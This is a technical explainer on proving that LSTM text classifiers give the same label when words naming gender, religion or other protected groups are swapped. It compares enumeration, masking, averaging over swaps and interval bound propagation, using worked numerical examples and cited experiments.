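# Certified fairness for recurrent text classifiers under substitution of protected-attribute words

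## Recurrent text classifiers and what a fairness certificate states

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as "toxic" or "harmless" for a forum comment. A protected attribute is a trait, such as gender, race, religion or sexual orientation, that should not change the label. Attribute substitution replaces words that name or signal such a trait with others of the same kind ("he" with "she", "Christian" with "Muslim") and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A classifier treats people equally under attribute substitution if its label stays the same after every such replacement, and a fairness certificate is a mathematical proof that it does. Such proofs are difficult for recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and carry a fixed-size state forward, because a change to an early word can alter every later step.

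The usual example of the problem comes from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), in which Garg, Perot and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on Wikipedia comments and tested it on short, harmless sentences. The classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. With "Muslim" in the same place the probability was 46%, with "Jewish" 28% and with "Christian" 4%. Words such as "gay" occur comparatively often in training comments that human raters marked as toxic, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. This classifier was a convolutional network, which looks at short windows of words, but a recurrent network trained on the same comments would be exposed to the same imbalance. The fault persists in commercial products. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann,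 Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five moderation services and found that the services frequently relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate speech.

### From words to a score

The network first replaces each word with a vector called an embedding, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Training places words that appear in similar contexts near one another. The vectors can also encode prejudice. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give the example of "computer programmer" lying closer to "male" than to "female". Replacing "she" with "he" in a text changes only that word's input vector.

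Take the sentence "She hates her boss", a complaint that a toxicity classifier should let pass. It has four words, two of which ("she" and "her") signal gender. The most widely used recurrent network, the long short-term memory or LSTM, processes their vectors x_1 to x_4 in order. At each step t it updates two state vectors, the cell state c_t and the hidden state h_t. In the form that Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use, with slightly different letters, the update is:

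```
f_t = σ(W_f [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_f)        forget gate
i_t = σ(W_i [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_i)        input gate
o_t = σ(W_o [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_o)        output gate
g_t = tanh(W_g [x_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g)     candidate
c_t = f_t * c_{t-1} + i_t * g_t          cell state
h_t = o_t * tanh(c_t)                    hidden state
```

The square brackets join the current word's vector to the previous hidden state. Training fixes the values in the matrices W and the vectors b. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and the asterisk multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of each entry of the old cell state to keep. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as determining whether to keep the memory's current value "or flush it". The input gate sets how much of the candidate, the new content, enters the cell state.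 The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

If a single entry of the cell state has an old value of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of −0.4, its new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.52. With an output gate of 0.5, the hidden value is 0.5 × tanh(0.52), or about 0.24.

Replacing "she" with "he" at the first step changes the hidden state h_1. Every gate at the second step takes h_1 as an input, so the gate values change there too, even though the word "hates" is unaltered. The cell-state update then multiplies one changed quantity by another, and a proof about an LSTM has to track these products through the whole text.

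After the last word, a linear layer turns the final hidden state into a score, s = w · h_4 + b, and σ(s) gives the probability that the text is toxic. The label is "toxic" if this probability exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. A classifier with several labels computes a score, or logit, for each and picks the label with the highest score. Designs vary at this step. The LSTM in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) runs over the text in both directions, averages the hidden states of all positions and passes the average through a small two-layer network.

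A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell state or output gate, but its two gates still take the previous hidden state as an input. A state-space model such as Mamba updates its state by the linear rule h_t = a_t * h_{t-1} + u_t. Xie and Alanwar (2026) stress in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* that a_t and u_t depend on the layer's input and never on the state.

### Which texts belong to the substitution set

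Every certificate refers to a substitution set, the set of all texts that the permitted exchanges can make from one text. Jia and colleagues define theirs position by position. For each word x_i they list the permitted replacements, including x_i itself, and the set contains every text that takes one word from each list. They worked with synonyms, but the definition carries over to protected attributes without change. If "she" may become "he" and "her" may become "his", the example yields four texts:

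- She hates her boss.
- He hates his boss.
- He hates her boss.
- She hates his boss.

Under independent choice, each gendered word can be swapped or kept regardless of the others. Under a consistent swap, all gendered words change together, so a text has only two versions. The difference grows quickly with length. A biography with twenty gendered words still has two versions under a consistent swap, but 2^20, about a million, under independent choice. Synonym lists produce far larger sets because nearly every word may have substitutes. The film reviews that Jia and colleagues used have a median of 10^31 variants.

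Garg and colleagues measured fairness by swapping every occurrence of two identity words and leaving all other identity words unchanged, a rule that fits neither description exactly. Swapping "she" and "he", for example, turns "She hates her boss" into "He hates her boss". During training they replaced each identity word at random, so training and testing used different sets of substituted texts.

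A proof for the independent set also covers the consistent swap, since the larger set contains the smaller one, but a proof for the consistent swap does not cover the mixed texts. The drawback of the larger set is that a mixed exchange can introduce another person, as in "She hates his boss." In other texts it produces contradictions that no one would write, and a classifier can lose its certificate because of them.

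Some word substitutions should arguably change the label. Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals and give the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", where only the first is a common insult. Requiring equal treatment of such pairs can harm the group the rule was meant to protect. Swapping words mechanically from a list also causes errors in languages with more inflection than English. When Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) swapped group terms in Dutch posts in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, they got adjectives with the wrong ending, and "speak Dutch" became "speak Latina". No verification method detects such cases, so whoever draws up the substitution set has to remove them beforehand, and the certificate is only as meaningful as that set.

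A certificate against synonym substitution does not also certify fairness, because a word's listed synonyms may leave out its counterpart for another group. Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* that a widely used synonym list includes "girls" and "women" as replacements for "girl", but not "boy".

### The property and its weaker form

Write f(x) for the label of text x and S(x) for its substitution set. The certificate then states:

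```
f(x') = f(x)   for every x' in S(x)
```

Pruksachatkun and colleagues, whose models were not recurrent, require f(x) = f(x') = y, where y is the correct label, so a classifier must be accurate as well as stable. One that labels "She hates her boss" and all its variants toxic satisfies f(x) = f(x') but fails their condition because the label is wrong.

A weaker requirement tolerates some movement in the score. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier assigns to "toxic". Garg and colleagues count a classifier as counterfactually fair, up to an error ε, if

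```
|p(x') − p(x)| ≤ ε   for every x' in S(x)
```

With ε = 0, the scores must be identical, which is a stricter requirement than an unchanged label. With a larger ε, a text can meet one condition but not the other. A bound of 0.1 guarantees a stable label for a text that scores 0.3, because no variant can reach the threshold of 0.5, but not for a text that scores 0.45. Conversely, a score can rise from 0.05 to 0.45 without changing the label, which may still matter if moderators review comments in order of score.

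Both conditions concern the worst member of the set. The counterfactual token fairness gap, which Garg and colleagues introduced as a measurement, is an average:

```
gap(x) = average of |p(x) − p(x')| over the altered texts x'
```

For a dataset, they average the gap over all texts that contain at least one identity word. Suppose an LSTM gives the four versions of the example, in the order listed above, the scores 0.30, 0.36, 0.55 and 0.44. Under the consistent swap, the label does not change and the gap is 0.06. Under independent choice, the gap is only (0.06 + 0.25 + 0.14) / 3 = 0.15, but "He hates her boss" crosses the threshold, so no certificate can exist.

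The gap also depends on the starting text. Over the same five sentences about gay, straight, Muslim, Jewish and Christian people, the scores that Garg and colleagues report give a gap of 0.78 starting from "Some people are gay" and 0.42 starting from "Some people are straight". A certificate does not depend on the starting text if every text in the set can be turned into every other, because a proof for one text then covers them all.

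### Certificates, attacks and the accuracy between them

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, formulate proving stability as a minimisation problem. They look for the permitted input that gives the lowest value of the right label's score minus another label's score. If that minimum is above zero for every other label, no permitted change can alter the prediction. They consider small numerical disturbances, such as noise in an image, but the same formulation holds for a substitution set.

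Finding the exact minimum settles every case, but doing so is NP-complete for neural networks, so the known exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Most methods therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum. Xie and Alanwar, for example, compute lower and upper bounds on each logit and certify a label when its lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others.

A method is sound if it never certifies a text whose prediction can change. It is incomplete if it may fail to certify a text whose prediction never changes. Suppose the smallest true lead in the example is 0.3, but a method can only show that the lead is at least −0.2. The method then returns no certificate, even though the label is stable. As Zhang and Sun (2025) note in *Correct-By-Construction*, a sound certificate is therefore sufficient but not necessary for fairness. They distinguish three verification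 outcomes: verified, falsified (someone has found a violation) and undecided. Chen and colleagues, who certify transformers for gender words, count every sentence without a certificate as unfair, even if its prediction is stable and the method only failed to prove it.

Some methods give a probabilistic guarantee. According to Li and colleagues, these methods may wrongly certify an unstable text, but only with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%. This probability comes from the method's random draws, not from the choice of text.

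An attack instead searches the substitution set for a text that changes the prediction. Finding one disproves any claim that the prediction is stable for the original text, but a failed search proves little unless it was exhaustive.

True worst-case accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly in every permitted version. It is usually infeasible to compute, but the two approaches together bound it. Certified accuracy, the share of test texts with both a correct label and a certificate, is a lower limit because an incomplete method may fail to certify some stable texts. Accuracy under attack, the share of texts that remain correct after the search, is an upper limit because the search may miss a damaging substitution. Clean accuracy, measured on the unaltered texts, is at least as high as accuracy under attack. For an LSTM that Jia and colleagues trained to withstand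 synonym substitutions, certified accuracy was 63.0% and accuracy under attack was 64.7%, so the true worst-case accuracy on those test reviews lay within that range.

Not all reports of certified fairness use this definition. Chen and colleagues define their fairness score as the share of sentences with a certificate. The formula does not require correct predictions, so a classifier that labels every sentence harmless would score 100%.

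### One text, every text, and groups of people

A certificate for "She hates her boss" is a local guarantee that covers only that sentence and its variants, so "She hates her landlord" needs its own proof. A certified accuracy of 63% summarises many such proofs. It can serve as an estimate for similar texts, but it does not guarantee anything about an individual new comment.

A global guarantee would cover every possible text. Zhang and Sun define local and global guarantees for tables of personal features. The local one, individual fairness for a sample, requires that one person receive the same output whatever their sensitive features. The global one, individual fairness for a domain, requires this for all combinations of the other features, so it implies the local one, but not the reverse. They cite an earlier attempt to verify the global property for 25 trained classifiers, which disproved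 it for 19, left 6 undecided and proved it for none. Text makes the task larger because a recurrent network accepts sentences of any length, so the domain is infinite. Global fairness is easy to reach if accuracy does not matter, since a network whose weights are all zero gives every input the same output. Zhang and Sun use this case to prove that a fair starting point for training exists.

Group fairness is a different kind of claim. It concerns rates over a whole dataset, such as the share of harmless comments about women that a classifier wrongly flags, compared with the same share for men. A common version is equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define for two groups A = 0 and A = 1, true label Y and prediction Ŷ as

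```
P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)   for y = 0 and y = 1
```

For y = 0 this equates the groups' false positive rates, and for y = 1 their true positive rates. It is one of several fairness criteria, which can conflict. Calibration, for example, requires a score to mean the same thing in each group. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates the result that, except in highly restrictive cases, equalised odds and calibration cannot both hold when the groups' base rates differ.

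Certifying a classifier on every text would not guarantee equalised odds. For example, a classifier might ignore gendered words and flag any comment containing "hysterical". No attribute substitution would change its labels, but if "hysterical" appears in 20 of 100 harmless comments about women and 5 of 100 about men, the false positive rates are 20% and 5%. The reverse can also happen. Garg and colleagues describe two identity words that occur only in separate contexts. A classifier that is correct in every context in the data satisfies equalised odds, but it can still fail on texts with the two words exchanged, which the data never include.

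Experiments show that one measure can improve while the other worsens. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, edited photographs of faces so that only the sex-related features changed, and trained a classifier to predict the same label for both versions. On one dataset, the share of pairs with differing predictions fell from 10.26% to 2.53%, while the largest difference in rates between the sexes rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. They attribute the result to traits such as hair length, which correlate with sex but which the editing was meant to leave unchanged, so the classifier could still use them. Vocabulary and topic could have the same effect in text classifiers.

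Bauer and colleagues found the opposite divergence in a Dutch transformer for hate speech detection. Further training on posts with swapped group terms reduced their best model's difference in equalised odds from 0.53 to 0.11. The model's substitution gap fell from 0.36 to 0.001 on harmless template phrases but rose from 0.11 to 0.20 on toxic ones, such as "destroy" followed by a group term.

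## Guarantees without bounds: trying every substitution or hiding the attribute words

The simplest way to certify "She hates her boss" is to run the classifier on all four versions of the sentence and compare the labels. If the labels agree, that proves the text is stable, because the certificate covers only those four versions. This method is sound, and it certifies every stable text. It needs no access to the weights, so it works for an LSTM, a transformer or a commercial service that returns only labels. The classifier only has to give the same output each time it receives the same text.

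### How many runs a proof takes

If any of k terms can appear at each of m positions, using the same term at every position gives k possible texts, while choosing the term at each position independently gives k^m.

```
one consistent swap among 6 terms               6 runs
independent choice among 6 terms, 5 positions   6^5  = 7,776 runs
four names, each from a list of 50              50^4 = 6,250,000 runs
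```

On a machine that classifies a thousand short texts a second, the second proof takes about eight seconds and the third an hour and three quarters, for a single text. A recurrent network can avoid some of this work, because texts that begin with the same words share states up to the first difference. If the five positions in the second case fall at words 1, 21, 41, 61 and 81 of a 100-word text, a one-directional LSTM needs 186,600 steps instead of 777,600. The work still grows exponentially with the number of positions, because the network has to process the text from the last substituted word onward 7,776 times.

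In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted how many times a convolutional network must run to check every combination of synonym substitutions or typing errors. A film review sentence had up to 5,136 variants with at most three synonym substitutions, and up to 1,436,026 with three typing errors. Longer news texts had up to 260,282 variants with two typing errors, and they could not test more than two.

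Attribute sets are often much smaller. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues trained a recurrent network (a bidirectional GRU) to predict people's occupations from online biographies. They then removed first names from 99,335 test biographies, swapped the pronouns and titles for those of the other gender, and compared the predictions with the original ones. The prediction changed for 4.6% of the biographies. They meant to measure bias, but for each of the remaining 95.4%, the two runs of the network also prove that its prediction is the same for that pair of texts.

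Testing only some of the substitutions can invalidate the proof. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) exchanges several sensitive words at once. In its example, "She is going to church, a white guy will be there too", four words can change, which gives 15 altered texts if each word has one alternative. Lohia keeps six of them, treating combinations across the two clauses as redundant because the clauses are grammatically independent. That may be reasonable for finding biased predictions, but an LSTM carries its state from the first clause into the second, so any of the nine omitted texts could receive a different label.

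Bounds become necessary when a text has many positions where words can be substituted independently, or when the substitution lists are long, as with names. Training against the worst case requires bounds with far fewer substitutions. The weights change after every training step, so every version must be run again, and 1,600 comments with 7,776 versions each would require more than 12 million runs per pass through the data. The bounds that Huang and colleagues compute take about as much computation as two runs, whatever the size of the set. A bound over a region of the embedding space also covers every word whose vector lies in it, including unlisted words, about which enumeration proves nothing.

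### Hiding the listed words

Blindness avoids the counting altogether. Before the network reads a text, a filter m replaces every listed word with the same placeholder, so that both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become "Some people are IDENTITY". The proof takes two lines:

```
m(x') = m(x)          for every x' in S(x)
f(m(x')) = f(m(x))    for every x' in S(x)
```

The network receives identical input in every case, so its architecture is irrelevant. Both the scores and the labels therefore match exactly, which satisfies Garg and colleagues' condition with ε = 0. In the example with names, one run replaces all 6,250,000. The argument holds for any text, so blindness gives a global guarantee for the listed words, which verification of an ordinary network rarely achieves.

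The proof requires that any two exchangeable words have the same placeholder. Since "her" can be exchanged with both "his" and "him", all three need a common placeholder. If "him" had a separate one, exchanging it for "her" would still change the classifier's input. The common placeholder hides the difference between possessive and object pronouns as well as the gender.

The filter must also run whenever the classifier is in use, not only during training. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the biographies, which left the accuracy of their recurrent network roughly unchanged. But when a biography contained "she", the network trained on filtered biographies gave the word more weight than the network trained on unfiltered biographies did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which hold information about "she" even if the word never occurs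 in the training texts.

### The experiments on Wikipedia comments

Garg and colleagues compared blindness with two training methods that come without a proof. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words exchanged and the original label kept. Counterfactual logit pairing leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

```
loss = classification loss + λ · Σ_x average of |g(x) − g(x')|
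```

Here g(x) is the logit, x' is a comment with its identity words swapped, and λ sets the weight of a difference. To reduce computation, they drew one random x' per comment at each step.

All the models were convolutional networks trained on about 160,000 comments. The methods could use 35 of the 50 identity terms in training. The other 15, twelve single words and three two-word terms, tested whether improvements carried over to terms outside the training list. The main measure was the substitution gap on harmless comments from another forum, each at most ten words long.

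In *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”*, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues repeated the experiments at Carleton College, also with convolutional networks. The original test comments were private, so they used the public Civil Comments collection. The absolute figures therefore cannot be compared across the two studies, but the changes from each baseline are informative.

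| Average gap on harmless comments | Garg, listed | Garg, held out | Zeng, listed | Zeng, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.175 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.024 | 0.126 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.020 | 0.035 |

In both studies, blindness gives a gap of exactly zero on listed words, as the proof requires, and has almost no effect on held-out words. Augmentation barely helped in Garg and colleagues' study but removed more than half of the gap in the replication. The number of copies may partly explain this difference. Zeng and colleagues added all 34 alternatives for each identity word, and when they added only one, chosen at random, the gap rose from 0.024 to 0.056. Garg and colleagues do not say how many they used.

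The studies also disagree about how much logit pairing harms performance. Garg and colleagues report that overall performance barely changed. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the scores separate toxic from harmless comments, stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for all methods. On comments with identity words, however, the methods that closed the gap recognised more of the harmless comments and fewer of the toxic ones. This drop in recognised toxic comments was much larger in the replication. With a large λ, the model reached its small gap by labelling most comments harmless, which Zeng and colleagues call a trivial solution. They suspect that their different test data made the problem worse.

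The gap is an average, so proving anything about a particular text requires enumeration or bounds, even for a model with a gap of 0.002.

Blindness provably gives sentences the same score when only the attribute word changes, but that score can be wrong for all of them. With blindness, Garg and colleagues' model gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.61, and the same score when "gay" was replaced with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim". At their threshold of 0.5, all four sentences are wrongly classified as toxic. The placeholder scored 0.54 on its own, having picked up the replaced words' association with toxicity. With logit pairing at λ = 5, the same sentences scored 0.13 or 0.14.

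The replication's blind model scored these sentences 0.998 with "gay", 0.083 with "Muslim", 0.050 with "Jewish" and 0.008 with "straight". According to the project's summary page, *Replication of Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, "gay" was a held-out word in its examples, but the other three were listed, so they should have received the same score. The likeliest explanation is that the filter did not run when the model scored these sentences.

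### Averaging over the swaps

A classifier can also keep the words and still be invariant if it scores every version of the text and averages the results. Let G be a set of swaps that forms a group, which means that any two swaps in succession are again a swap in G and that each one can be undone. Exchanging all male and female words is the smallest useful example, since doing it twice restores the text. Write gx for the text that results from applying swap g to x, p for the original score and F for the average. For any swap h in G,

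```
F(x)  = (1/|G|) Σ_g p(gx)
F(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ_g p(ghx) = F(x)
```

The last step holds because, as g runs through the group, the combined swap gh also takes every value in the group exactly once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order.

The invented scores for the four versions of "She hates her boss" average about 0.41, so the averaged classifier labels all four harmless, including "He hates her boss", which the LSTM alone would flag.

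A mechanical pronoun swap that turns "him" into "her" and "her" into "his" fails the group condition, because applying it twice turns "him" into "his". Averaging over the whole substitution set is enough in that case, provided that every member of the set generates the same set.

Averaging requires one run for each member of the substitution set, on every text the classifier handles. A consistent gender swap takes two runs, while five positions that can each independently take any of six terms require 7,776. Averaging over a random sample takes fewer runs, but the result is no longer exactly invariant.

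*Equi-Tuning* (Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2022) applies this construction to existing models. It treats the more general case in which the output is also text, and a swap in the input should produce the same swap in the output (equivariance). The method therefore reverses the swap in each output before averaging. A classifier's output needs no reversal, since a label such as "toxic" contains no gendered words.

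They tested recurrent networks on translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The training data contained "jump" only on its own, and an ordinary LSTM got 0.0% of the longer test commands right. Averaging over the exchange of "jump" and "run" and training for 10,000 more steps raised the same LSTM's accuracy to 97.9%. Gordon and colleagues' LSTM, which has the symmetry built in from the start, reached 98.3%.

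For protected attributes, Basu and colleagues tested GPT-2, a transformer that generates text, with the pairs man and woman, Black and White, and gay and straight. Averaging reduced the differences in how respectfully the model wrote about the groups, with a negligible effect on how well it predicted ordinary text. Some difference remained, even though the averaged model, given the same random seed, produced sentences that were identical apart from the swapped words. They traced it to the classifier that graded the sentences, which scored a sentence differently when "gay" replaced "straight".

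The guarantee for whole sentences requires someone to sort the entire vocabulary into words that swap and neutral words. Basu and colleagues also offer a relaxed version that leaves doubtful words out, but this version loses the sentence guarantee. A follow-up, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models* (2023), likewise notes that its relaxed variants need less computation but may not be equivariant.

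Later work on recurrent networks has used other kinds of words. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) extends Gordon and colleagues' network to eight interchangeable verbs, using a GRU with about 130,000 parameters. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar property for a recurrent model whose input symbols can be permuted. Nobody appears to have published a recurrent classifier averaged over identity words, though it would need no new mathematics.

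### What equal treatment costs

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, calculate the smallest possible loss of accuracy. They consider tables of personal features, not text, and assume that the attribute A is independent of everything else that determines the features, which they call U. They also assume that U can be recovered exactly from the features and A. The best predictor that treats both versions of a person equally is then an average of the best unconstrained predictions, weighted by how common each group is. Its extra loss, measured by cross-entropy, is

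```
I(A; Y | U)
```

This is the information the attribute gives about the correct label Y once everything else is known. If the attribute is irrelevant to the label, the loss is zero. Suppose two words are equally common and that, in a certain context, a comment is toxic with probability 0.9 if it contains one and 0.1 if it contains the other. Averaging over the two words gives 0.5 for both, and the loss is about 0.53 bits per comment, more than half of the one-bit maximum for a yes-or-no label.

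Under the same assumptions, the best blind predictor is identical to this average because hiding A leaves exactly U, so in theory the two methods are equally accurate. In practice, a blind predictor usually has to be retrained on filtered text but needs only one run per prediction. Averaging works with an already trained model but requires running it on every version of the text.

The attribute does carry information in hate speech detection. Garg and colleagues examined 83 toxic comments that their baseline caught but the model with λ = 5 missed, and judged that 27 would change meaning if the identity word changed. In *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) masked 77 group terms for BERT, a transformer. The F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts found with the share of flagged posts that are hateful,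 fell from 73.3 to 71.2 on the network Gab and from 78.5 to 70.9 on the forum Stormfront. Logit pairing restricted to plausible substitutions kept the Gab score at 73.3 and raised the Stormfront score to 82.0, but it gives no guarantee for any single post.

Ramponi and Tonelli (2022), in *Features or Spurious Artifacts*, masked more selectively. They hid neutral identity words such as "muslim" and "woman" but left slurs visible, because slurs are real evidence of hate speech. With BERT, this improved fairness on data from all four platforms they studied, but it reduced robustness when they tested a model on a platform it wasn't trained on.

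The more basic weakness is the list itself, because a filter that misses a word can make treatment even less equal than before. "Christian" was a held-out word for Garg and colleagues, so their blind model received it unfiltered and gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.16, against 0.61 for "Some people are Jewish". That difference of 0.45 was up from 0.24 without any treatment. Even with a complete list, the rest of a text can still reveal a person's gender or religion.

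Filtering with a language model is more flexible than filtering with a word list, but it doesn't guarantee that every attribute word is removed. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) let two transformers, GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model, send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. If the redaction is correct, the removed information cannot influence the copy. But when told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 33% of its redacted questions, and Qwen did so in 78%.

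## Interval bounds through an LSTM and training against them

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids running the classifier on every version of a text, and it leaves the attribute words visible to the classifier. It runs the network once, on ranges instead of single numbers, and computes lower and upper bounds for every value in the network, layer by layer and word by word, up to the score. These bounds hold for all texts in the substitution set. If the whole range of the score lies on one side of the threshold, every version receives the same label.

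Interval bound propagation (IBP) was already in use for images when two groups applied it to text in 2019. Huang and colleagues used it on convolutional networks and left recurrent ones to future work. Jia and colleagues added the rule for bounding products, which an LSTM needs. Both groups worked with synonyms, but the arithmetic is the same for protected-attribute words because IBP operates on word vectors, regardless of what the words mean.

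### The rules for each operation

The first step turns a list of words into a box. For each coordinate j of the embedding, Jia and colleagues take the smallest and the largest value among the permitted words at that position:

```
l_j = min of φ(w)_j over the permitted words w
u_j = max of φ(w)_j over the permitted words w
```

Here φ(w) is the vector of word w. A word with no allowed substitutes gives a box of zero width. For "she" and "he", the two vectors are at opposite corners of the box, which also contains many vectors that don't correspond to any word.

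The gates then form weighted sums of the word's vector and the previous hidden state. For a sum with weights a and constant b, the limits are the centre minus and plus the radius:

```
centre = a · (l + u)/2 + b
radius = |a| · (u − l)/2
```

The bars replace each weight with its absolute value, because a negative weight contributes most when its input is at the lower end of its interval. σ and tanh are increasing, so applying them to the endpoints of an interval gives the endpoints of the result.

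Products are the part peculiar to gated networks. The extreme values of a product of two intervals always occur at their ends, so IBP multiplies out the four combinations and keeps the smallest and the largest. Take an input gate between 0.5 and 0.7 and a candidate between −0.2 and 0.4:

```
0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10      0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20
0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14      0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
```

Suppose "she" produces a gate of 0.5 and a candidate of 0.4, while "he" produces 0.7 and −0.2. The product of gate and candidate can then only be 0.20 or −0.14. IBP bounds the gate by [0.5, 0.7] and the candidate by [−0.2, 0.4], so it bounds the product by [−0.14, 0.28]. A product of 0.28 would require the gate from "he" and the candidate from "she". Although each separate interval is exact, the product's bound is too loose because IBP does not track that the gate and candidate depend on the same word.

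IBP adds the lower limits of the two products to get the lower limit of the new cell state, and adds their upper limits to get its upper limit. It then bounds one more product for the output gate and one more weighted sum for the linear layer, which gives a range for the score. IBP certifies the text if that range does not contain the threshold or, with more than two labels, if the correct label's range lies above all the others. The method is sound because the range from each rule includes every value its inputs allow. These ranges also include other values, which makes the method incomplete.

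### Four words through a small network

The invented network below has a single cell, which is enough to follow the box through "She hates her boss". Its forget gate stays at 0.9 and its output gate at 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

```
i_t = σ(0.85 x_t + h_{t-1})
g_t = tanh(0.42 − 0.62 x_t − 2 h_{t-1})
c_t = 0.9 c_{t-1} + i_t g_t
h_t = tanh(c_t)
s   = 2 h_4 − 1
```

Each word vector is a single number: 0 for "she" and "her", 1 for "he" and "his", −1 for "hates" and 0.5 for "boss". The first word gives the same gate and candidate as in the product above. All four versions are easy to run, so we can compare the true range of the cell state with the range that IBP computes.

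| Word read | True range of c | IBP range of c | True width | IBP width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she / he | −0.14 to 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| hates | 0.11 to 0.37 | 0.00 to 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| her / his | −0.22 to 0.20 | −0.67 to 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.49 |
| boss | 0.00 to 0.08 | −1.23 to 1.38 | 0.08 | 2.61 |

"Hates" is the same in every version, but at that step the IBP range grows while the true range shrinks. The weight of −2 causes both changes. A higher state after the first word lowers the next candidate, which brings the versions' states closer together. IBP bounds the retained state and the new content separately and then adds their highest values, although no version produces both. After "boss", the four versions have almost the same state, but the IBP range is about thirty times as wide as the true range.

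The true scores of the four versions run from −1.00 to −0.84, which corresponds to a probability of toxicity between 0.27 and 0.30. All four are well below the threshold of 0, so the model classifies them as harmless. The IBP range runs from −2.69 to 0.76. Because this range contains the threshold, the text gets no certificate.

Errors of this kind can build up along the text, so Jia and colleagues expected looser bounds for recurrent networks than for other networks. Xie and Alanwar examine an extreme case in which 4,096 bytes of licence text come before the review the network must classify.

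### Why group words are harder than synonyms

The bounds depend on the size of the first box, and the way synonyms are chosen tends to keep that box small. Jia and colleagues allow a word to change only into one of its eight nearest neighbours, within a fixed distance, in a space of "counter-fitted" vectors, which have been trained further to move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart. The classifier takes different vectors, called GloVe, as input, so nearness in the counter-fitted space does not guarantee a small box, but words so alike in meaning will often be close in both spaces.

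The distance between replacement words matters even when they are synonyms. Huang and colleagues suspected that their bounds were loose because the replacements lay far apart in the GloVe space, so they tested the convolutional classifier with counter-fitted vectors instead. IBP then verified up to 33.2% more sentences, with the largest gain for a normally trained network and a single substitution. Accuracy on unaltered text fell slightly.

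Words such as "gay", "Jewish" and "Muslim" are put in a substitution set because they name groups, not because their vectors are close. The vectors for "he" and "she" may well be close, since the two words occur in much the same sentences, but "gay" and "Jewish" occur in rather different ones. Neither study reports distances between words for different groups. Counter-fitting would probably increase some of these distances, because it pushes antonyms apart, and WordNet, one of the two databases behind the vectors that Huang's group used, lists "man" and "woman" as antonyms.

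The length of the list adds to the problem. If each coordinate follows a normal distribution over the vocabulary, and the listed words are no closer to one another than words drawn at random, the expected side of the box is

```
2 words      1.13 standard deviations
6 words      2.53
50 words     4.50
```

Fifty first names are surely more alike than fifty random words, so the last figure is pessimistic for names. Treating the words as random is less unrealistic for a list of unrelated identity terms.

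A box also covers far more than the word vectors it must contain. If two words' vectors differ by d_j in coordinate j, and a gate gives that coordinate weight a_j, swapping the words changes the gate's weighted sum by Σ a_j d_j, where positive and negative terms largely cancel. The IBP interval has width Σ |a_j d_j|, because it ignores this cancellation. With 300 coordinates and random weights and differences, the interval is on average about fourteen times as wide as the true change, even before the LSTM multiplies any gate outputs.

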